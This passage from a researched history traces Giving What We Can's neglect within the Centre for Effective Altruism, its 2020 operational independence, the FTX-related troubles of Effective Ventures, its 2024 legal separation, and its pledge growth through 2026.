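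But at least one trustee did not expect the pledge to slow as much as it did. In the 2017 grant write-up, Beckstead gave a 71% probability that GWWC would have between 3,500 and 5,000 members on 1 January 2018, and only 7% that it would have fewer. GWWC's current data show 3,372 pledges by the end of 2017, slightly below that range, though these data may not match the count he had in mind. Still, his forecast is hard to reconcile with a settled decision by the board to let growth fall.

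Another explanation is CEA's growing interest in longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and especially in the risks from artificial intelligence. CEA acknowledges this shift. Its 2018 *Effective Altruism Handbook* gave far more attention to AI than to any other cause. From late 2017 until early 2021, the reading list on the movement's main website covered longtermist causes but left out global poverty, then the community's most popular cause. Max Dalton, who led CEA from 2019, wrote in December 2019 that CEA had "a history of pushing longtermism in somewhat underhand ways".

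Critics infer that this was why CEA neglected GWWC, though CEA has not said so. The inference is weakened by the fact that the pledge had been open to every cause since its wording changed in 2014, so a longtermist could take it and promote it as readily as anyone else. The influence was probably indirect. GWWC's best-known case for giving rested on global poverty, while CEA's staff increasingly cared about other problems and were trying to find people to work on them full-time.

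### The critique of 2022 and the missing evaluation

In September 2022 a critic submitted a long assessment of CEA's community-building projects to the EA Criticism and Red Teaming Contest. CEA and GWWC staff checked drafts without knowing who wrote them. The critic argued that CEA had underinvested in GWWC, leaving the movement smaller and effective charities with less money than they might have had. The critic also complained that CEA's list of mistakes mentioned the lack of staff but only its minor results, such as the broken form, and omitted slower growth.

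The critic also accused CEA of hiding the reason for the slowdown. CEA's 2017 updates described work to promote GWWC and improve the signup process, but did not mention that the pledge had lost priority. When a public analysis in 2018 treated the loss of priority as the cause, the head of GWWC commented on the analysis without objecting. Other people trying to build the movement needed the right explanation to know whether to guard against neglect or careless recruitment.

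Dalton replied that CEA had never presented the list as complete and had since added many of the critic's points. CEA had deliberately left out others because Dalton distinguished mistakes from work that was merely "suboptimal". He defended CEA's habit of sharing evaluations with its board and funders rather than with the public, arguing that public reports took staff time and that much of the evidence was hard to publish.

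The critic was right about GWWC, and CEA largely conceded the point. In its current list, CEA writes that the lack of staff time "likely caused slower growth" in both pledges and donations. GWWC's list of April 2023, which otherwise follows CEA's closely, does not include those words. CEA has still not estimated how much the neglect reduced pledges or donations, and its examples are still the technical faults.

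The critic also complained that CEA kept using old figures. When Dalton set out plans for 2021, he valued a pledge at $73,000 over a member's lifetime, an estimate based on donations up to 2014. Giving What We Can's *2020–2022 impact evaluation* (2023) put the value the organisation generated per pledge at $22,000. The methods differ, and the later calculation leaves out the ten largest donors, but the gap shows the risk of planning with such an old estimate.

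The complaint about members who drop out is less fair. The critic contrasted GWWC's early figure of about 6% with a 2019 survey analysis in which about 40% of members did not report giving enough to keep their pledge. The 6% appears to count people who had formally left. In its own review of 2014, GWWC's lowest estimate was that 45% of members had kept their pledge, which already allowed for a shortfall larger than 40%.

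Sources disagree about when GWWC last evaluated its impact before 2023. The critic dated the last report to 2014 in one place and 2015 in another, while GWWC gives 2016. They seem to mean different documents. An impact report covering 2009 to 2014 was available by the time GWWC was raising money for 2015. The Giving What We Can review of giving in 2014 came later, as it includes figures up to October 2015, and GWWC told the critic that it had analysed 2014 pledges in 2016. The last analysis is therefore better dated to 2016, though it mainly describes 2014. GWWC published its next evaluation, covering its work from 2020 to 2022, on 31 March 2023. Neither evaluation covers 2017 to 2019, which was most of the time that Wise ran GWWC alongside another job.

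## Operational independence in 2020 and legal separation in 2024

In April 2020 CEA began looking for a way to stop running GWWC. In *CEA's plans for 2020*, Dalton (2020) wanted CEA to concentrate on the places where people discuss effective altruism, such as local groups, conferences and the forum. He did not think CEA was especially well placed to promote effective giving, so he planned to spin off its two fundraising projects, GWWC and Effective Altruism Funds (EA Funds). Both had a different focus from the rest of CEA, and he thought they could achieve more with more staff time.

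A reader commenting on the Centre for Effective Altruism's forum copy of the plan asked what had changed since the 2016 merger to justify reversing it. Dalton replied that the circumstances had changed less than CEA's view of the merger, which "hasn't worked out as well as we hoped". He had not been involved in the original decision and was unsure whether it had been a reasonable bet. But he and the trustees thought GWWC was falling short of its potential inside CEA, and GWWC had already run well on its own.

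Another reader described a wider problem in which CEA would announce a project, other people would stay away from it or fail to get funding for it, and CEA would not do it either. A CEA staff member agreed. The pledge was probably an example, since few people would start a second 10% pledge while CEA owned the well-known one.

A third reader asked whether GWWC and EA Funds should leave together, because they shared users and parts of a website. Dalton thought it was probably better for them to leave separately.

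### A leader of its own

Wise announced in July 2020 that Luke Freeman would take over from her. She wrote in Giving What We Can (2020) that GWWC "deserved more time and attention than I could give it". Freeman had taken the pledge in 2016, worked in marketing and technology for 15 years, and helped lead effective altruism groups in Australia. He ran GWWC from Sydney. He rebuilt the website, improved communication with members, and began holding events for them.

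GWWC was still very small. The Centre for Effective Altruism counted one full-time post there from the third quarter of 2020 and put the year's cost at $61,000. The 2021 budget was four times as large, at $246,000, but well under half of what Hutchinson's team had planned to spend in 2016.

Freeman passed his probation in October 2020 and began reporting to the board of CEA the charity instead of to Dalton. Jonas Vollmer, the new head of EA Funds, did the same in December, and Freeman, Vollmer and Dalton announced the change on 22 December. GWWC now made its own decisions, but CEA's operations staff still supported it and the charity's trustees oversaw it. From 2021 it would also raise its own money, though the charity would still receive the donations.

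80,000 Hours already worked this way because it had stayed out of the 2016 merger, and GWWC reached the same position four years later. The new arrangement restored only part of the federal model. CEA kept its work on local groups, where the old teams had overlapped, so GWWC could become independent without reviving the dispute over that work.

Freeman inherited poor information about whether members kept their promise. In December 2020 he and his colleagues were "relatively confident" that the retention rate was between 10% and 86%, and expected it to be above 50%. Giving What We Can continued to make mistakes under his leadership. It later admitted that between 2020 and 2022 some of its charity pages were out of date without any warning to readers. It also claimed on its front page to have "found" four high-impact cause areas, which implied research it had not done.

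### How much GWWC grew

The December announcement credited Freeman with tripling new pledges compared with the same period of 2019. The rise over the whole year was smaller, at about 1.9 times:

| Year | New members | Change from previous year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 528 | |
| 2020 | 1,005 | +90% |
| 2021 | 1,125 | +12% |
| 2022 | 1,390 | +24% |
| 2023 | 928 | −33% |

Both claims can be true, because the tripling refers to Freeman's first three months. If people had joined at an even rate in 2019, three months would account for 132 of that year's 528 new members, and triple that is 396. The other nine months of 2020 would then have brought in 609 people, up by about half from 396 a year earlier. More people join during the Christmas giving season than in the middle of the year, so the number that tripled was probably below 132, in which case growth over the rest of the year was more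 than half.

Some of that growth probably came before Freeman. CEA wrote that many of GWWC's numbers had increased "more rapidly" since he joined, which implies they were already rising. The announcement also mentions the writer Sam Harris, who had discussed the pledge on his podcast, and growth in the wider movement. Donations to EA Funds rose by 45% in the same year, which fits a general rise in giving, although EA Funds also had a new leader and was gaining donors through GWWC's website. In December Freeman was running a pledge drive, the method that had worked well before 2017. The recovery therefore had several causes, but having a full-time leader with time to run a drive was probably one of the larger ones.

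The fall in 2023 is harder to measure because GWWC's data by pledge start year show a steeper one, from 1,520 to 584. The figure of 584 fits better with Giving What We Can's estimate that yearly pledge growth in 2023–2024 was about 40% below that of 2020–2022. *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation* reports that new 10% Pledges grew by 24% in 2025, and Giving What We Can's *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026) puts that year's number at about 1,100, which implies roughly 890 in 2024. Averaging 890 with 928 for 2023 gives a drop of 23% from the table's 2020–2022 average, while using 584 gives 37%.

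Totals for members' donations need more caution than the membership counts. During its 2023 impact evaluation, GWWC found that its records of one very large recurring donation had been wrong since 2014, with a $96 million difference between the amount reported and the amount given. GWWC corrected its database and set up an alert for very large entries. The error did not affect its estimates of what a pledge is worth, because it had left this donation out of its impact evaluations.

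Older public totals do not. In 2020, for example, Dalton wrote that members had logged over $125 million, a sum that may include much of the error. Subtracting a proportional share would not correct that total, because an error spread evenly would exceed $10 million a year, and members recorded only $6.94 million in total for 2015. Either most of the error arose later, or the figures published for 2015 left the donation out.

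A single entry could distort the total this much because giving is so concentrated. Freeman (2023) told a forum reader that less than 1% of donors gave about half of all recorded donations.

### Effective Ventures and the collapse of FTX

GWWC told its donors on 15 September 2022 that its parent charity was changing its name to the Effective Ventures Foundation. According to Giving What We Can's *Announcement* (2022), the change reflected the growing number of organisations in the charity and would not affect how GWWC worked or handled donations. The American charity kept the old name a little longer. By November the two charities, together called Effective Ventures (EV), housed eleven projects and three independent researchers.

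Their money had grown even faster. The British charity's income rose from £18.7 million in the year to June 2021 to £140.6 million the following year, according to Open Charities' *Effective Ventures Foundation*. Its management had not kept up. Zach Robinson, who took charge of the American charity in January 2023, wrote in *Reflections and lessons from Effective Ventures* that in mid-2022 EV had one in-house lawyer, who had only just started, and that neither charity had a chief executive, so volunteer boards made the decisions. He said that board members gave more time than is usual at a charity, but that each project got less board time than a typical charity does, and that there was no policy for what would happen if one project put the others at risk.

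FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange and one of EV's funders, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. A court later convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud. Beckstead and MacAskill, two of the three people who had been legally responsible for GWWC in 2013, were still EV trustees. Beckstead was also chief executive of the FTX Foundation, and MacAskill was an unpaid adviser to its Future Fund. EV excluded both from its decisions about FTX.

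GWWC was exposed to all this because it was not a separate legal entity, so a claim arising from any one project was a claim against the charity that housed them all. Some EV projects had also spent money that the FTX Foundation had promised but not yet paid, which in effect used up EV funds not committed to any project. For the rest of 2022, staff of every project needed central approval before commenting publicly on FTX. Robinson acknowledged that speaking out might have helped CEA but exposed other projects to legal risk with no benefit to them.

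The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, opened a statutory inquiry on 19 December 2022 into whether the trustees had protected the charity's assets and how they handled governance, relations with funders and conflicts of interest. Its report, *Charity Inquiry* (2024), concluded that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" after FTX collapsed, ring-fencing the £3.3 million and $300,000 that the charity held from FTX and its affiliates. It found no evidence of unmanaged conflicts of interest over FTX money, or that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests.

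The Commission was more critical of the charity's earlier practices. Trustees had received no formal training on conflicts of interest, and until October 2022 they did not have to declare potential conflicts when they joined the board. Staff had not always followed the charity's financial policies, and it had no dedicated finance team until 2022. The inquiry also covered the trustees' response to a past safeguarding incident involving one of them, which they had reported in February 2023. The Commission advised them to strengthen their safeguarding policies further.

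These findings clear the trustees of misusing FTX's money, but they support the case for GWWC leaving the charity, because for most of its time there it had depended on financial controls that the regulator considered weak.

EV settled with the FTX bankruptcy estate for $26.8 million, the full amount the two charities had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. About $4.2 million came from the British charity. Robinson announced the settlement in Effective Ventures' *EV updates*, published on 13 December 2023. He reported that the law firm Mintz had found no evidence that anyone at EV knew of the fraud, and said that every project would leave EV and become a separate legal entity.

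### Leaving the charity it had helped to create

GWWC announced its own departure the same month, but it was not simply reacting to EV's decision. It had already begun preparing, and had incorporated Giving What We Can USA on 27 September 2023, eleven weeks before EV's announcement. According to Robinson, one reason for closing the group was that most of EV's projects had said they wanted to leave.

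Freeman said in the Giving What We Can announcement that independence would let GWWC fit its structure and governance more closely to its mission, manage its own legal and reputational risks, show outsiders more clearly how it worked, and control its operating costs. The second reason is the most directly related to FTX. The others would have applied even without FTX, because EV's boards had to serve projects with very different needs. Dalton's 2020 arrangement had given GWWC control over its strategy but not over these matters.

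GWWC's American side separated first, and an older version of the Giving What We Can page on legal structure described GWWC in the UK as an EV project and GWWC USA as a separate charity working with it. GWWC founded its British company on 25 January 2024, and the Charity Commission registered it as a charity on 23 April. Two of its five trustees, Peter Cockhill and Andrew Sutton, joined only in June and July, according to the Charity Commission's *Trustees GIVING WHAT WE CAN UK*. GWWC also had to move its brand, contracts, databases and donation platform, and re-enrol each programme it raised money for. EV ran GWWC in Britain until 25 August 2024, and GWWC announced its legal independence six days later.

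| | December 2020 to August 2024 | Since August 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal entities | CEA the charity (later EV UK) and its US counterpart | Giving What We Can UK and Giving What We Can USA Inc. |
| Boards | Responsible for every project in the group | Five UK trustees and five US directors, responsible only for GWWC |
| Chief executive | Freeman, reporting to the group's boards | Freeman until September 2024, then Sjir Hoeijmakers |
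| Operations | CEA's operations staff, later EV's | GWWC's own staff |

GWWC still has two legally separate charities, each of which makes its own grant decisions. Robinson had warned that this structure causes friction, particularly with two boards and two chief executives. GWWC has reduced the problem by appointing one chief executive for both charities, and the chair of the British board, Zuber Nosimohomed, also sits on the American board. Neither Ord nor MacAskill sits on either board. Kaufman, the blogger who traced the history of the pledge's wording, is one of the American charity's directors.

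Giving What We Can (2024) soon reported practical benefits, including faster processing of bank transfers and of gifts of shares or cryptocurrency. It again listed greater control over costs, but its yearly costs in 2023–2024 were about 2.5 times those of 2020–2022, partly because of the separation and partly because it was investing in growth. Its giving multiplier, the money it generates for effective charities per dollar spent, fell from 30 to 6 as costs rose and fewer people pledged.

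The separation also coincided with a change of leader. In *Stepping down from GWWC*, Freeman (2024) wrote that the previous 18 months had worn him down and that he wanted more time with his family. GWWC had roughly doubled its number of 10% Pledges in his four years as leader. Hoeijmakers, who had already led the organisation during Freeman's parental leave, took over as interim chief executive on 2 September and later got the job permanently, after a search run by members of GWWC's own boards.

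### The former group today

GWWC has used its independence to narrow its work. *Announcing our 2025 strategy* (2025) made the 10% Pledge GWWC's core focus and set a long-term goal of one million pledgers giving $3 billion a year. At the time, almost 10,000 people had taken the 10% Pledge, and they gave nearly $50 million a year to high-impact charities. The goal requires about a hundred times as many people but only sixty times as much money, partly because the million would include people who take trial and other pledges. GWWC retired ten other initiatives in 2025 and has ruled out evaluating charities itself. CEA's policy in 2016 was nearly the opposite, as it made the pledge one of many routes to impact.

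The number of GWWC's 10% Pledgers passed 10,000 in 2025, a year later than Freeman had hoped. That year GWWC grew from 10 to 16 core staff and raised its multiplier to 7. For 2026 it aimed for about 1,500 new 10% Pledges. In 2025 it planned to double its pledge community by the end of 2027, but in its 2026 strategy it pushed this back to the end of 2028, when it expects to have more than 20,000 pledgers.

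GWWC still has difficulty checking whether people keep the pledge. It can see donations from only about 30% of pledgers, and it has some weak evidence that many of the others are not meeting their commitment. In its evaluation for 2025, it also found that people drop out faster than it had thought. It has now made getting people to keep the pledge a priority alongside recruitment.

GWWC still recruits through its former parent. CEA reports that at least 151 people took the 10% Pledge at its conferences in 2025. That is about one in seven of the year's new pledgers. The two organisations also still do well or badly at the same times. Participation in CEA's programmes fell in 2023 and 2024, when GWWC's growth was slow, and rose by 20–25% in 2025, almost exactly as much as new pledges did.

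80,000 Hours completed its own separation in May 2025. It now consists of a non-profit company that runs its services and a charitable foundation that handles donations and owns its intellectual property. Some ties to the old group remain, as it listed CEA's chief operating officer, Anna Weldon, on both boards. It has focused increasingly on careers that could help make artificial intelligence go well, so the two founding projects now have much less in common than in 2012.

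EA Funds left CEA's management with GWWC in 2020 but, unlike GWWC, merged back into CEA on 1 July 2025. EA Funds and CEA had planned to merge when they left EV, but leaving was taking too long, so they merged while still part of EV. CEA, too, needed staff to become independent, and its operations team grew from 5 people to 16 during 2025.

At the start of 2026, CEA was the last project left in EV and aimed to leave by the middle of the year. When a reader asked why it would still leave now that EV had no other projects, CEA answered that EV's structure required separate chief executives in Britain and America, while the structure it was designing would need only one.

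Robinson expected both EV charities to wind down and probably dissolve once the last project had left. In 2026 the British charity was still registered under its original number, 1149828, with three trustees. Its register entry still listed GWWC among the projects it "currently" ran.
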